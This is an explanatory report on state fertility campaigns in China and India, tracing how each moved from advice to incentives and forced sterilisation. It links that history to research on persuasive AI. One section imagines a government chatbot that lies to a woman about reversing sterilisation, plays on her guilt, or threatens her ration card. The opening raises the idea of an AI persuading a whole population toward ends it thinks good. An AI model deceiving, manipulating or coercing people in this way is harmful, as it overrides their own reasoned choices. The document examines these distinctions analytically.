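# State fertility campaigns, the slide from persuasion to coercion, and what it implies for persuasive AI

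## What separates persuasion, pressure and coercion in a fertility campaign?

A fertility campaign is an organised attempt, usually by a government, to change how many children people have. Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany campaigned for more births before the Second World War. Since the 1950s many governments have campaigned for fewer, and in recent decades a growing number have tried to raise births. Governments have used posters, radio plays, nurses at the door, cash, fines, legal limits and forced surgery. China, India, Singapore, Iran and Romania ran five of the best-known campaigns. These campaigns are also relevant to the newer worry that an AI system more persuasive than any person might try to change how a whole population behaves, for ends that it or its operators think good.

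Fear of overpopulation goes back at least to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows exponentially and the food supply at best linearly. Andersson, Brandstedt and Torpman (2021) recount in *Review article*, a survey of the ethics of population policies, that this fear became widespread only at the end of the 1960s, after Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968). The Ehrlichs discussed incentives and penalties, but also putting temporary sterilants in water or staple food while the government rationed the antidote. In the same year, a United Nations conference in Tehran declared that parents have a basic right to decide the number and spacing of their children, and campaigns since then have faced a conflict between that right and the aim of reducing births.

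### Births, replacement and aims

Demographers judge a campaign mainly by the total fertility rate, which is the number of children an average woman would have if a given year's birth rates lasted through her life. According to Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2024), the United Nations calculates it for a hypothetical group of women who all survive through the age bands from 15–19 to 45–49. The rate is the sum of the children born in each band. If women aged 25 to 29 have 100 children per 1,000 women in a year, that band contributes half a child (0.1 a year for five years). When many couples postpone a birth, the rate drops even if they all eventually have as many children as they planned, so a sharp fall during a campaign does not prove that families became smaller.

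Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which a population holds steady in the long run without migration, about 2.1 children per woman. It is above 2 because women bear slightly more boys than girls and some girls die before they can have children. The world's rate has fallen from almost 5 in 1950 to about 2.2, and China's is now about 1, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* In August 2026 Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the worldwide threshold nearer 2.2, because child mortality is higher in poor countries, and concluded that humanity has probably dropped below replacement for the first time. The UN's central projection still puts that drop two decades away, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

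Antinatalist policy aims to lower births and pronatalist policy aims to raise them. Some governments have pursued both, one after the other.

### One couple and a third child

Suppose a couple, Ana and Joseph, have two children and would like a third, but their government wants smaller families. The mildest step is for a clinic to tell them which contraceptives exist, how often they fail and what another pregnancy would risk. This adds to what they know without removing any of their options. Slogans and stories come next. Singapore used the slogan "Please stop at two", and India had a television serial, *Hum Log*, with family planning woven into its plot. These try to change what the couple wants, often without giving them facts or reasons to consider. Then a health worker visits them at home, asks about their plans and comes back the following month, which makes the campaign harder to ignore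 unnoticed than a poster.

From here the government changes the consequences of the choice. It pays Joseph two months' wages if he has a vasectomy, or it puts a third child at the bottom of the list for the local school and takes away the family's place in the queue for a flat. Social pressure involves other people. The village head visits the couple in the evening, and the neighbours learn that they will lose a bonus if Ana becomes pregnant. A legal limit makes the third birth an offence, with a fine larger than the couple's yearly income. Finally, the government uses physical force. Police take Joseph to the clinic, or officials take a pregnant Ana to an operating table.

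A pronatalist government can use most of the same means. Suppose Ana and Joseph want to stop at two children. The posters now promote large families, the bonus goes to parents of three, and the tax office charges couples who have too few. Coercion works differently, though, because a state can prevent a birth with one operation, but to compel one it has to take away every way of avoiding it. It therefore bans abortion, restricts contraceptives and looks for women who evade the rules.

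The order is rough. Hickey, Rieder and Earl (2016), in *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change*, use a similar "coercion spectrum", with education and health care at one end, forced abortion and sterilisation at the other, and changes to preferences and incentives in between. They defend the middle steps as climate policy. But where a measure falls depends on its size and on the people it reaches. A small fine may trouble Ana and Joseph much less than a village that stops speaking to them. John Stuart Mill thought that public opinion can be as constraining as law for anyone who depends on the goodwill of others. A payment too small to sway a salaried couple might decide the matter for a hungry one.

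### Violations and red flags

*Achieving the Goal of the London Summit on Family Planning* (Hardee, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is the usual starting point for a definition of coercion in this field. It reviewed documented and alleged cases since the 1960s, found no commonly held definition, and proposed one. It defines coercion as actions or factors that compromise a person's autonomy, agency or liberty in using contraception or deciding about children "through force, violence, intimidation or manipulation".

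Hardee and colleagues then sorted five programme practices and classed two as violations. The first is enforced limits on the number of births, such as the two-child rule that Myanmar imposed in 2013 on Muslim Rohingya in two townships. The second is mandatory contraception, which includes any procedure done without the client's knowledge or against her or his will. Mandatory contraception can also take less dramatic forms. In the early days of the contraceptive implant, many providers refused to remove it before five years were up, sometimes arguing that it had cost too much to waste, and Hardee and colleagues count that as coercion too.

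They call social pressure, targets and incentives red flags. A target here is a number of births, operations or contraceptive users that officials must reach by a date. The label is weaker because each practice has a harmless form that ordinary programmes need. Staff talk to local leaders to make contraception respectable, managers set goals so that they can tell whether clinics work, and clinics refund bus fares and a day's lost wages. The same practices can also lead to coercion without anyone ordering it. In Peru in the 1990s, health workers said that they had to meet government targets for sterilisation and could lose their jobs if they fell short. The campaign sterilised between 200,000 and 300,000 women, and about 2,000 cases of forced sterilisation have reached the Peruvian government and the Inter-American human rights system.

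Hardee and colleagues also kept the definition narrow because false accusations do damage. In the 1980s a rumour spread that the Indonesian government had forced 57% of women in East Timor to use injectable contraceptives. In fact 7% of women used any contraception, and 57% of those users, or 4% of all women, used the injectable. Investigators found no evidence of coercion, but donors were still reluctant to fund family planning there decades later.

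Hardee and colleagues deliberately left pronatalist policies out of their review, so none of the five practices in their scheme covers an abortion ban. This gap matters for Romania and for Iran's later policy. Their definition still covers a ban that the state enforces by intimidation, because such a ban compromises a woman's liberty to decide about children just as a birth limit does.

### Does a payment to a poor couple coerce them?

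Incentives are the hardest of the red flags to judge. Suppose that Ana and Joseph live on less than a dollar a day, and a clinic offers Joseph $100 for a vasectomy. He still wants a third child, but he accepts because the money will feed the two he has. The sums come from *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019), which poses the problem for a trial of a blood pressure drug. The same reasoning applies here, though a vasectomy is much harder to reverse than a course of tablets.

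Many philosophers would say that the clinic has widened Joseph's choice and coerced nobody. Their view descends from Robert Nozick's 1969 article, whose argument is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. In Nozick's account, one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes an action less attractive than not taking it, and the other person then refrains, at least partly to avoid that consequence. (A man whom police drag to the clinic makes no choice, so Nozick's account does not cover him. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* treats such cases as a separate type, physical coercion.) Threats coerce in this way, but offers do not. Unlike an offer, a threat would leave the person worse off than a baseline, the situation he would otherwise be in. On this account the clinic has made Joseph an offer, because turning it down leaves him no poorer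 than he was the day before.

Much then depends on what "otherwise" means, as Nozick saw. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain thing. That is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the victim prefers. Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), always used the moral one. He argued that a proposal coerces only if it would leave the person worse off than he ought to be, which usually means violating his rights, and if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Joseph may well have no reasonable choice, but the clinic does not owe him $100, so on Wertheimer's test it has not coerced him.

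A government, unlike a clinic, may already owe people the benefit it offers. If the state owes destitute families food aid but releases Joseph's share only after he has a vasectomy, it is threatening to withhold what is already his, even if it calls this an offer. Millum and Garnett concede in a footnote that researchers who work for a government may have duties of this kind. In the five countries, the payer was nearly always the state, so the conclusion that offers never coerce is least secure for the campaigns this report examines.

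The opposing answer is that the clinic uses Joseph's need to get its way. Joel Feinberg held that an offer coerces when it leaves a person no choice but to comply or suffer something unacceptable; his example is a millionaire who will pay for a dying child's treatment if the mother sleeps with him. David Zimmerman also required that whoever makes the offer be keeping the person from something better. Millum and Garnett keep Wertheimer's analysis of whether consent is valid, but add a second concept, coercion as subjection. Joseph is coerced in this sense if he agrees because it is his only way to avoid an outcome he finds unacceptable, the clinic has helped to make it his only way by making the offer, and he does not share the clinic's purpose. All three conditions hold here, since the clinic wants fewer births and Joseph wants food. His consent is still valid, but he has been harmed by having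 to serve someone else's ends.

On Millum and Garnett's account, cutting Joseph's payment from $100 to $10 would not make him freer, because his poverty constrains him either way, and a man who would agree for $10 is no freer than one who holds out for more. A larger payment at least compensates him, although ethics committees tend to think smaller sums are safer. Millum and Garnett also find no evidence that payments make people decide worse, a separate worry known as undue inducement.

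Hardee and colleagues propose testing for coercion by asking clients whether they would have made the same decision without the incentive. This test is too broad, because any incentive that works changes somebody's decision. A clerk who moves to a better-paid job would fail it just as Joseph does. Programmes also need to ask whether the person could have afforded to say no. Asking both questions would tell them something about who is in Joseph's position. Until they do, "red flag" is about the right description of the payment.

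### How AI researchers sort the same means

In research on persuasive AI, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation, and divides persuasion into rational and manipulative kinds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, uses these distinctions to test a model. Rational persuasion supplies facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's options.

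Suppose Ana asks a government chatbot about sterilisation. If it gives her the real failure rates and answers her objections, that is rational persuasion. If it tells her that the operation is easy to reverse, it deceives her. If it plays on her guilt about the two children she can barely feed, it manipulates her, even if everything it says is true. If it warns her that her ration card will stop working after a third birth, and the state would enforce this, it coerces her.

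The main disagreement with Hardee and colleagues is over manipulation. They count it as a means of coercion, while Akbulut and colleagues count it as a subset of persuasion. The lie about reversing the operation is therefore coercion in family planning research and harmful persuasion in AI research. Someone who says that an AI system "only persuades" may be right under the AI definition but badly wrong under the family planning one. Usage also varies within AI research. Jones and Bergen (2024) note in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that some authors use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues say that coercion works through "irresistible incentives". They mean threats of physical harm, but read literally the phrase would include Joseph's $100, which Wertheimer would not count as coercion.

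Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm in itself, even when the person ends up no worse off, but the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This is the important difference for a well-meaning campaign, because its organisers will always believe the outcome is good.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence while shaming the client, and a selection of true facts can mislead. Most family planning posters fall somewhere between the two. A picture of a smiling family of four contains no argument and no lie. Hickey and colleagues would class it as a nudge, which influences people without requiring them to deliberate but leaves their options open.

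The five countries differed in their aims and in how far they went to achieve them. The dates below mark each country's first national programme or decree.

| Country | Aim | Start date | Strongest means used |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Lower births; later, raise them | Mid-1950s | Physical force: forced abortion and sterilisation |
| India | Lower births | 1952 | Physical force: forced sterilisation |
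| Singapore | Lower births; later, raise them | 1966 | Lost benefits for larger families |
| Iran | Lower births; later, raise them | 1967 | Legal restrictions on contraception, sterilisation and abortion |
| Romania | Raise births | 1966 | Abortion ban with prison terms and compulsory gynaecological examinations |

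## How did China move from birth-control advice to enforced birth limits?

When the Chinese Communist Party took power in 1949, its policy was to raise births. Mao Zedong, the party's leader, had just called China's big population "a very good thing". The new government paid child subsidies and banned contraceptives, abortion and sterilisation, according to *Illegal births and legal abortions*, a study of Chinese population law. There were a few exceptions, such as allowing a woman to be sterilised, but only if she was at least 35 and had six or more children, one of them aged ten or above (White, 2016, *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*). White, a political scientist, attributes these rules more to conservative doctors in the health ministry than to Mao. Thirty years later, officials were forcing women with two children to be sterilised.

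### Advice, twice abandoned

After officials tallied the first national census in 1954, party leaders began to worry about feeding everyone. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) collects remarks by Mao that don't fit his reputation as a lifelong enthusiast for large families. In a February 1957 speech, he complained that factories had plans for cloth, tables and steel while nobody had a plan for producing people. He called this "anarchism" and wondered aloud about a ministry of birth control. Editors cut the passage from later versions of the speech. That October he proposed a ten-year programme, with three years of pilots and publicity, three of promotion and expansion, and four of "universal implementation".

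Universal implementation did not have to involve force, but Mao was already assuming that the state would decide how many births the country needed. The Chinese term for the policy, *jihua shengyu*, means birth planning. Whyte, Wang and Cai refuse to translate it as "family planning", because family planning helps couples have the number of children they want. White explains that the term also tied birth control to socialist economic planning, so opponents could not easily attack it as Malthusian.

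The campaign of the 1950s was mild in practice. The government allowed and publicised contraceptives, and in 1957 it widened legal access to abortion. Robert Guillain, a French journalist living in China, nevertheless guessed that year that the government might be the first able to make birth control compulsory, because a committee in every street could set quotas and monitor married couples.

Mao lost interest in birth control in 1958. He expected the Great Leap Forward, his crash programme of industrialisation and collective farming, to solve the food problem, and said that a population above a billion would be fine. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. In the early 1960s the premier, Zhou Enlai, revived the campaign. He admired Japan, where birth rates had dropped quickly, and said it was best for people to be sterilised after two children. In 1965 he proposed China's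 first national target, to cut population growth to 1% a year by the end of the century. Then the Cultural Revolution, the purge that Mao launched in 1966, stopped the campaign.

In *China's One Child Policy*, a 2024 annotated bibliography, Whyte judges these voluntary campaigns largely ineffective. The cities were an exception, with a total fertility rate of 3.2 by 1970, but they held fewer than 20% of China's people, and the national rate was still close to six. The judgement is fair, but the campaigns were a poor test of voluntary birth control because politics interrupted each one after only a few years. China's leaders therefore turned to compulsion without learning what steady advice and free contraceptives would do in the villages.

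### "Later, longer, fewer"

In 1971 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a report that set goals for population growth. The population had grown by 2.5% in 1970, and the goal was to cut annual growth to 1% in the cities and 1.5% in the countryside by 1975. For 1980 the leaders set tighter goals of 0.6% in the cities and 1% in the countryside. Premier Zhou Enlai created a bureaucracy to meet these goals. It provided free contraceptives, abortions and sterilisations, and monitored local birth targets, which officials received in addition to their existing quotas for grain and steel.

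The campaign's slogan was "later, longer, fewer". "Later" referred to marriage. Brides had to be over 25 and grooms 27 or 28 in cities, and 23 and 25 in the countryside, although the 1950 marriage law allowed women to marry at 18 and men at 20. "Longer" meant at least four years between births. "Fewer" meant at most two children for an urban couple and three for a rural one. By the middle of the decade a new slogan was "One is not too few, two is enough ...", and officials were urging villagers to stop at two as well.

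Suppose that Ana and Joseph, the couple from the previous section, had worked in a Chinese factory in 1975. A birth planning worker would have kept a file on Ana's past births, her contraception and often the dates of her periods, to catch an unplanned pregnancy early. Some factories had a quota for births. If Ana had no place in the quota, she was not supposed to become pregnant, even if she had fewer than two children. If she did, birth planning workers would have visited repeatedly to press her to have an abortion, and they would have pressured Joseph and the relatives too. They might also have threatened to deny the baby household registration, which a family needed to get ration coupons and schooling for a child.

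In a village, the couple could have had a third child, but the workers would then have pressed Ana to accept sterilisation or an intrauterine device (IUD). The workers trusted city women more to keep using contraception, but still checked their periods.

The table compares the scale of the first years of this campaign with 1983, the worst year of the one-child policy. It uses health ministry statistics that Whyte, Wang and Cai reproduce.

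| Operations in the year (millions) | 1971 | 1973 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUD insertions | 6.17 | 13.95 | 17.8 |
| Sterilisations (women only in 1971 and 1973, both sexes in 1983) | 1.74 | 2.95 | 20.7 |
| Abortions | 3.91 | 5.11 | 14.4 |

Over the same decade, the total fertility rate dropped from about 6 to between 2.7 and 2.8. This was one of the fastest declines on record, and it happened before the one-child policy began.

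### When did the coercion begin?

Popular accounts often date the coercion from 1980. *‘China's Worst Policy Mistake’?*, a ChinaFile review of books on the one-child policy, calls the 1970s campaign voluntary and credits it with halving births "without coercion". Whyte, Wang and Cai found similar statements in scholarly work. The State Council set national goals that covered rural areas in 1971, yet a 2014 article in the journal that published their paper claimed that the state never extended its limits to the countryside and set no national targets until the late 1970s.

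Specialists also disagree about how coercive the campaign was. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, lists several who think it was largely voluntary or had popular support, and several, himself included, who stress coercion. The first list includes a 2010 article by Wang and Cai that called the period a "golden age" of China's fertility decline. Five years later, Wang, Cai and a third scholar described the same period as highly coercive.

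Whyte, Wang and Cai argue that the operation counts "can hardly be construed" as a sign of voluntary birth planning. That conclusion seems too strong for the early 1970s, because insertions will rise steeply when a government starts offering free IUDs in a country that had few, even if nobody forces anyone. The figures for 1979 are harder to explain that way. In a single year, before the government formally announced the one-child policy, sterilisations of women rose from 2.51 to 5.29 million and abortions from 5.39 to 7.86 million.

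Better evidence comes from people who lived under the campaign. Whyte and William Parish interviewed former villagers in Hong Kong in 1972–74 and former city residents in 1977–78, and both groups described the stricter enforcement. They had left China, so they may have disliked its government more than most, but their descriptions of the records and quotas are specific, and a form for recording such data survives from the early 1970s. A 1982 survey also supports their accounts. William Lavely and Ronald Freedman used it to show that early in the 1970s educated and urban women had fewer children, as they do in most countries. As enforcement tightened, education and urban residence became weaker predictors of how many children a woman had, which one would expect if officials were holding everyone to the same limit.

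The anthropologist Steven Mosher witnessed the end of this period in a Guangdong village in 1979–80. Local officials confined dozens of pregnant women in the production brigade's headquarters for days or weeks and harangued them until they agreed to abortions.

White gives a softer account of the decade. She writes that pressure grew only gradually and that free contraceptives mattered most, because many couples already wanted fewer children. She may well be right about those couples, but the limits were aimed at people who wanted more. A woman who wanted a child outside the quota faced repeated harassment and a threat to the child's rations and schooling. Under Hardee and colleagues' definition, this is an enforced limit on births, one of their two outright violations. By that definition, China was coercing people by the early 1970s, though probably not everywhere and not with the force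 it used later.

### The missile scientist's projections

The leadership wanted a harsher limit even though births had more than halved in ten years. Deng Xiaoping, who emerged as leader in 1978, had promised rapid growth in income per person, at first to $1,000 by 2000. Because income per person is total income divided by population, fewer births looked like a quick way to raise it. In October 1978 the government adopted the line "one is best, two at most", and in June 1979 it launched a compulsory campaign, according to *Are only-children different?*, an experimental study of people born around that time.

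The scientific case for birth limits came from Song Jian, a missile scientist. UCI Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. At a conference in Sweden in 1978, Song became interested in the models behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that predicted global collapse if growth continued unchecked. His access to computers back in China gave him an advantage over the country's demographers, and he projected the population a century ahead for families of one, one and a half, two, three or more children. Song and his co-author Li found that with three births per woman, China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050. They put the country's ideal population in about 2080 at 700 million or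 less, which it could reach only with a fertility rate close to one.

Song and Li's published figure of 3 billion is consistent with simple arithmetic. At three births per woman, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before (3 divided by the replacement level of 2.1). The seventy years to 2050 span about two and a half generations, so China's population of almost a billion would grow to nearly two and a half times its size. China also had so many children and teenagers that its population would have kept growing for decades even at replacement level, and this additional growth brings the total to roughly 3 billion.

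The assumptions were weak. The population would reach 3 billion only if fertility stayed at three births per woman for seventy years, yet it had just fallen from six to below three in ten years. White adds that the underlying data were faulty and inadequate. The ideal of 700 million had even less basis, because it depended on farming, technology and living standards a century later, which no population model can predict. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who interviewed Song, writes in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that he modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily". Many Western scholars had by then criticised or dismissed the methods he borrowed.

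Song's group also left out what the limit would do to people. In *The Chinese biopolitical*, Greenhalgh (2009) writes that the regime used the defence scientists' research to declare one child "the only solution", whatever the social costs. Other Chinese specialists had warned of those costs at the time. One of them, Liang Zhongtang, spoke of a "terrible tragedy" and proposed allowing two children, born late and well apart. In 1985 John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that Liang's plan could have kept the population under the government's ceiling of 1.2 billion in 2000 without a one-child limit.

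Scholars still disagree about how much Song mattered. Greenhalgh argues that he persuaded the leaders and broke a political deadlock. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), she traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, challenging the usual view that it was purely a communist invention. According to Whyte, Wang, Cai and Baochang Gu think the party had already decided on one child and used Song's figures only to justify it. Hints of the limit in speeches and press articles from 1978 and 1979 favour this second view, but the party's deliberations remain secret. On either account, the projections let the leaders present a political choice as a scientific necessity, which made it easier to dismiss critics.

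### One child, 1980 to 1983

In September 1980 the party leadership published an open letter in all newspapers, telling party members why they should have only one child. The leaders wrote that without action the population could reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century and the country would stay poor. They raised the fear that parents would kill or abandon baby girls, but discounted it. Party members were to go first, and younger ones were to sign a one-child pledge and be sterilised after the first birth.

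The one-child limit was formally still a matter of persuasion. In *What a Picture of China's One-Child Policy Leaves Out*, where Li, Greenhalgh and Thornber each respond to a documentary film, Greenhalgh points out that the Chinese verb was *tichang*, to advocate, and that the limit had no force as national law until 2001. But the party backed the limit and had people in every workplace and village.

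Every couple now needed an official permit for each child, including the first. Provinces added rewards for couples who stopped at one, which could include free health care and priority in school admissions, and penalties for those who had a second. These parents might lose bonuses and pay rises, or in the cities their jobs and housing. Women of childbearing age had to have gynaecological examinations, monthly or quarterly in the towns, and officials pressed those with an unplanned pregnancy to abort it at once. New rules often came with three months' notice, which did not help women who were already pregnant without a permit.

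Most city dwellers complied. Urban fertility had already dropped to about 1.5 births per woman by 1978, and employers controlled so much of a family's life that defiance was too risky. Villagers were less willing to comply. They had no pensions, and a daughter usually moved to her husband's family when she married, so a couple without a son could expect a destitute old age. Posters could not change that, and many village officials privately agreed with their neighbours.

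Villagers hid, bribed officials or attacked the birth planning teams, and some killed newborn daughters so they could try again for a son. According to White (2019) in *Policy Case Study*, the leadership could then either relax the limit and rely on education, or sterilise enough people to make further births impossible. It chose sterilisation, and late in 1982 it launched a drive to end all third and later births.

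Medical teams arrived in villages unannounced. At worst, officials forced women onto trucks and took them to the township headquarters for an abortion, a sterilisation or an IUD. Some officials pulled down houses or locked up grandparents to make a woman give in. Officials had to meet sterilisation targets by a deadline, and meeting the target replaced reducing births as their goal. They therefore also sterilised many women who had long since finished having children and were using contraception reliably. Those operations prevented hardly any births.

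### The rural exceptions and the one-veto rule

In 1984 the leadership partly relaxed the one-child limit. White thinks it feared a breakdown of authority in the countryside, and reports of infanticide were multiplying. Most rural couples whose first child was a girl could now have a second, usually after a few years' wait. Demographers call this the 1.5-child rule. Ethnic minorities had never had to stop at one, and couples in which both partners were only children could have two. By the late 1990s, according to Greenhalgh, a strict one-child limit applied to only about a third of couples, and the 1.5-child rule to another 54%.

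Enforcement loosened as well, since village officials found it easier to report false numbers than to fight their neighbours. The 1990 census showed that the population had exceeded the plan. In the harsher political climate after the army crushed the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the leaders told officials to use "shock attacks" against resistance.

They also shifted most of the responsibility for results from grassroots workers to local party secretaries and other senior officials, under what became known as the "one-veto rule". An official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or even his post, however well the local economy had done. Whyte, Wang and Cai date the change to the end of the 1980s, while White dates it to the early 1990s. In 1991 the number of operations jumped again.

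ChinaFile's review describes a case that shows what such a rule could lead to. At the end of 1992, Li Qiuliang, a 23-year-old woman in Hunan province, was seven months pregnant with official permission. Her local officials had unused birth slots for 1992 and feared exceeding their 1993 quota, which would cost them pay or rank. They formed an "early birth shock brigade" and made a doctor induce labour before the new year, despite his protests. The baby died after nine hours, and Li was left disabled. Since the birth was already permitted, inducing it early did not serve even the policy's own aim and benefited only the officials.

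Greenhalgh warns against telling the whole history through such cases. In 25 years of fieldwork she met many women who were grateful for the limits, including professionals in Beijing who could now refuse a mother-in-law's demands for more grandchildren. Most people she spoke to were ambivalent. Many also evaded the rules. From 1979 to 1999 couples had between 82 and 135 million unauthorised births, though these fell from 32% of all births in the early 1980s to 7% in the late 1990s. The policy was no less coercive towards those whom officials caught, but a general picture of either terror or consent would be wrong.

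Greenhalgh writes that the state largely replaced physical force with incentives and fines after 1993. A 1995 document banned seven practices, including detaining or beating offenders and their relatives, destroying houses and crops, and refusing permitted births in order to meet a target. The fines were typically two to seven years' income, by Goodkind's account, compared with two to seven months' income under Vietnam's two-child policy. But as late as 2012, officials forced Feng Jianmei to abort a seven-month pregnancy, and the photographs her family put online caused a national outcry.

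### From limits to subsidies

China's demographers had been asking the government to relax the one-child limit since the 1990s, but the leaders feared a baby boom. The leaders acted only after the 2010 census confirmed how fast the population was ageing and how many more boys than girls were being born. From 2014 a couple could have a second child if either spouse was an only child. Surveys had suggested that as many as 40% of one-child couples wanted another, yet of the 11 million couples who qualified, only 1.7 million had applied by September 2015. From January 2016 every couple could have two children, and the government offered women free surgery to remove IUDs and reverse sterilisations. Births rose to 18.5 million that year but had fallen to 15.2 million by 2018. In 2021 the government raised the limit to three.

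White suggests that by this time young people wanted small families anyway, after decades of economic growth and relentless official teaching about the costs of children. If so, the persuasion eventually had some effect that has been hard to undo.

The government now pays parents to have children. *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists a tax-free subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three, which started in 2025, and a free final year of kindergarten. By August 2026, more than 25 million small children had received that year's subsidy. *China Has Screwed Up Really, Really Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the government has also ended a tax break on condoms and other contraceptives. Yicai Global's *China Vows to Stabilize New Births by Optimizing Housing Support Measures* reports that on 23 October 2026 the State Council promised more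 help with taxes, social security and housing to "stabilize" the number of births. Apart from the tax change, which mildly discourages contraception, these measures are incentives and services. None of them penalises couples for having fewer than two children, a future possibility that Karen Thornber, writing with Li and Greenhalgh, raised a few years after the one-child policy ended.

So far births have kept falling, apart from a small recovery in 2024. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) gives 10.62 million births for 2021, 9.02 million for 2023, 9.54 million for 2024 and 7.92 million for 2025, the lowest since 1949. With 11.31 million deaths, the population shrank by 3.39 million in 2025. Future births depend heavily on marriages, because few Chinese couples have children outside marriage. Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to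 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* reports that 4.65 million couples married in the first nine months of 2026, the fewest for that period in 18 years. Easy Mandarin News' *Fewer People Are Getting Married in China* (2026) reports that the population researcher Yi Fuxian expects slightly more than 8 million births in 2026 and little over 7 million in 2027.

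## How did India get from family planning advice to the mass sterilisations of 1976?

In 1952 India became the first country to adopt family planning as national policy. For two decades its ministers called the programme voluntary, and unlike China's leaders they answered to voters, courts and a free press. Officials sterilised more than eight million people in the year to March 1977, after the prime minister had postponed elections, censored newspapers and suspended the right to challenge an arrest in court.

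### Advice and its refusals

The First Five Year Plan left much of the family planning work to women's organisations. Middle-class volunteers went into villages and slums, held meetings and directed women to clinics that stocked foams, jellies and diaphragms. Sreenivas's *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* draws on the volunteers' reports, which record many refusals. In June 1960 a volunteer, S. K. Khan, visited ten houses in Mahomedpur village. She could not hold a meeting there because villagers had heard that family planners would give injections and "stop children being born completely".

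Villagers told Dhanvanthi Rama Rau, a leader of the family planning movement, that children worked in the fields, helped in the house and supported their parents in old age. She found this thoughtful, and could only reply that spacing births would make mothers and children healthier. A woman in an industrial district of Madurai said her family could afford to be large because everyone in it earned. In Kerala, a father of fourteen asked whether the government would help him raise them. In Bombay, mothers came to the clinic for free milk, and the staff then tried to interest them in birth control.

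Many volunteers and officials blamed ignorance. One report from Kerala complained of "peculiar notions" about children as a gift from God. Sreenivas thinks the rumours expressed a sensible fear of childlessness among people who had no other security. Her evidence is fragmentary, since the volunteers chose what to write down, but a later survey also suggests that ignorance was a poor explanation. In *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank staff paper, Gulhati (1977) cites interviews from 120 villages in Uttar Pradesh in 1971–72. Two-thirds of the wives knew of contraceptive methods and nearly half wanted no more children, but only 14% were using contraception. They had little contact with the programme's workers and disliked the contact they had. Many couples in those villages already agreed with the government's message, but the programme was failing to serve them.

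### The loop

By the early 1960s persuasion looked like a failure. The 1961 census showed that the population had grown by 21% in ten years, faster than demographers had predicted. In Punjab, a Harvard-led team had spent seven years visiting villagers with advice and contraceptives, but most remained uninterested or opposed. India then fought wars with China and Pakistan, the monsoon failed, and the United States linked its food aid to population control. Ministers began to speak of birth control as a war. The planning minister, Asoka Mehta, warned that "some will get hurt", according to Prakash's *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*.

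The new method was an intrauterine device, the Lippes loop. It was attractive because it worked for years after one decision and a woman needed medical help to remove it, whereas a woman using the pill had to decide every day to continue. Two Indian consultants thought it "hazardous to entrust the pill to our women". At a 1962 conference in New York that promoted the loop, a doctor, Robert Wilson, suggested that "perhaps the individual patient is expendable in the general scheme of things".

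In 1965 the government set targets of 20 contraceptive loop insertions per 1,000 people in towns and 10 in the countryside, enough to reach about four million women. Staff inserted 800,000 loops in the first year. That proved too slow, so from October 1966 the government paid each state 11 rupees per loop to divide between the woman (the "acceptor"), the staff and a "motivator". The motivator could be almost anyone who brought her in, including her husband or a neighbour.

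The haste hurt many of the women. The Population Council, an American organisation that promoted the loop, had supplied a million unsterilised loops, with one inserter for every twenty. Doctors had little training, worked fast in temporary camps and rarely saw a patient again. Staff often ignored complaints of pain and heavy bleeding. Word spread, and insertions fell steeply from 1967.

Officials again blamed rumour. Govind Narain, who ran family planning, said that midwives who sold abortions were spreading stories about cancer and death. A Bombay gynaecologist, B. N. Purandare, complained of women's "silly notions" while conceding that some had bleeding and cramps. If officials believed that women refused the loop because they were irrational, and not because it made them bleed, they could ignore the women's reasons and look for something that worked on them anyway, instead of providing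 better doctors. Harry Levin, a Population Council consultant, had already recommended ballpoint pens and "small plastic gadgets" as rewards. On the tea estates of Assam, after three girls under 13 had miscarried, a chief medical officer gave their husbands a choice between making them "volunteer" for a loop and going to the police station.

### Quotas and camps

After the loop failed, officials relied increasingly on sterilisation, which, like the loop, takes one decision but is much harder to reverse. Madras state had pioneered the payments, giving patients 30 rupees and motivators 10. In 1966 the central government began giving every state 30 rupees per vasectomy and 40 (later 90) per tubectomy, the operation for women. Sterilisations rose from about 7,000 in 1956 to 1.8 million in 1967–68, when 90% of the patients were men.

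Many people accepted a contraceptive loop or sterilisation because they were hungry and needed the payment. In Bihar, 100,000 people did so during the famine of 1966–67, and 200,000 did the next year, most of them choosing sterilisation, which paid better. The number rose similarly in Madhya Pradesh in its third year of drought. If the state already owed these starving families relief, making the money depend on surgery was closer to a threat than to an offer.

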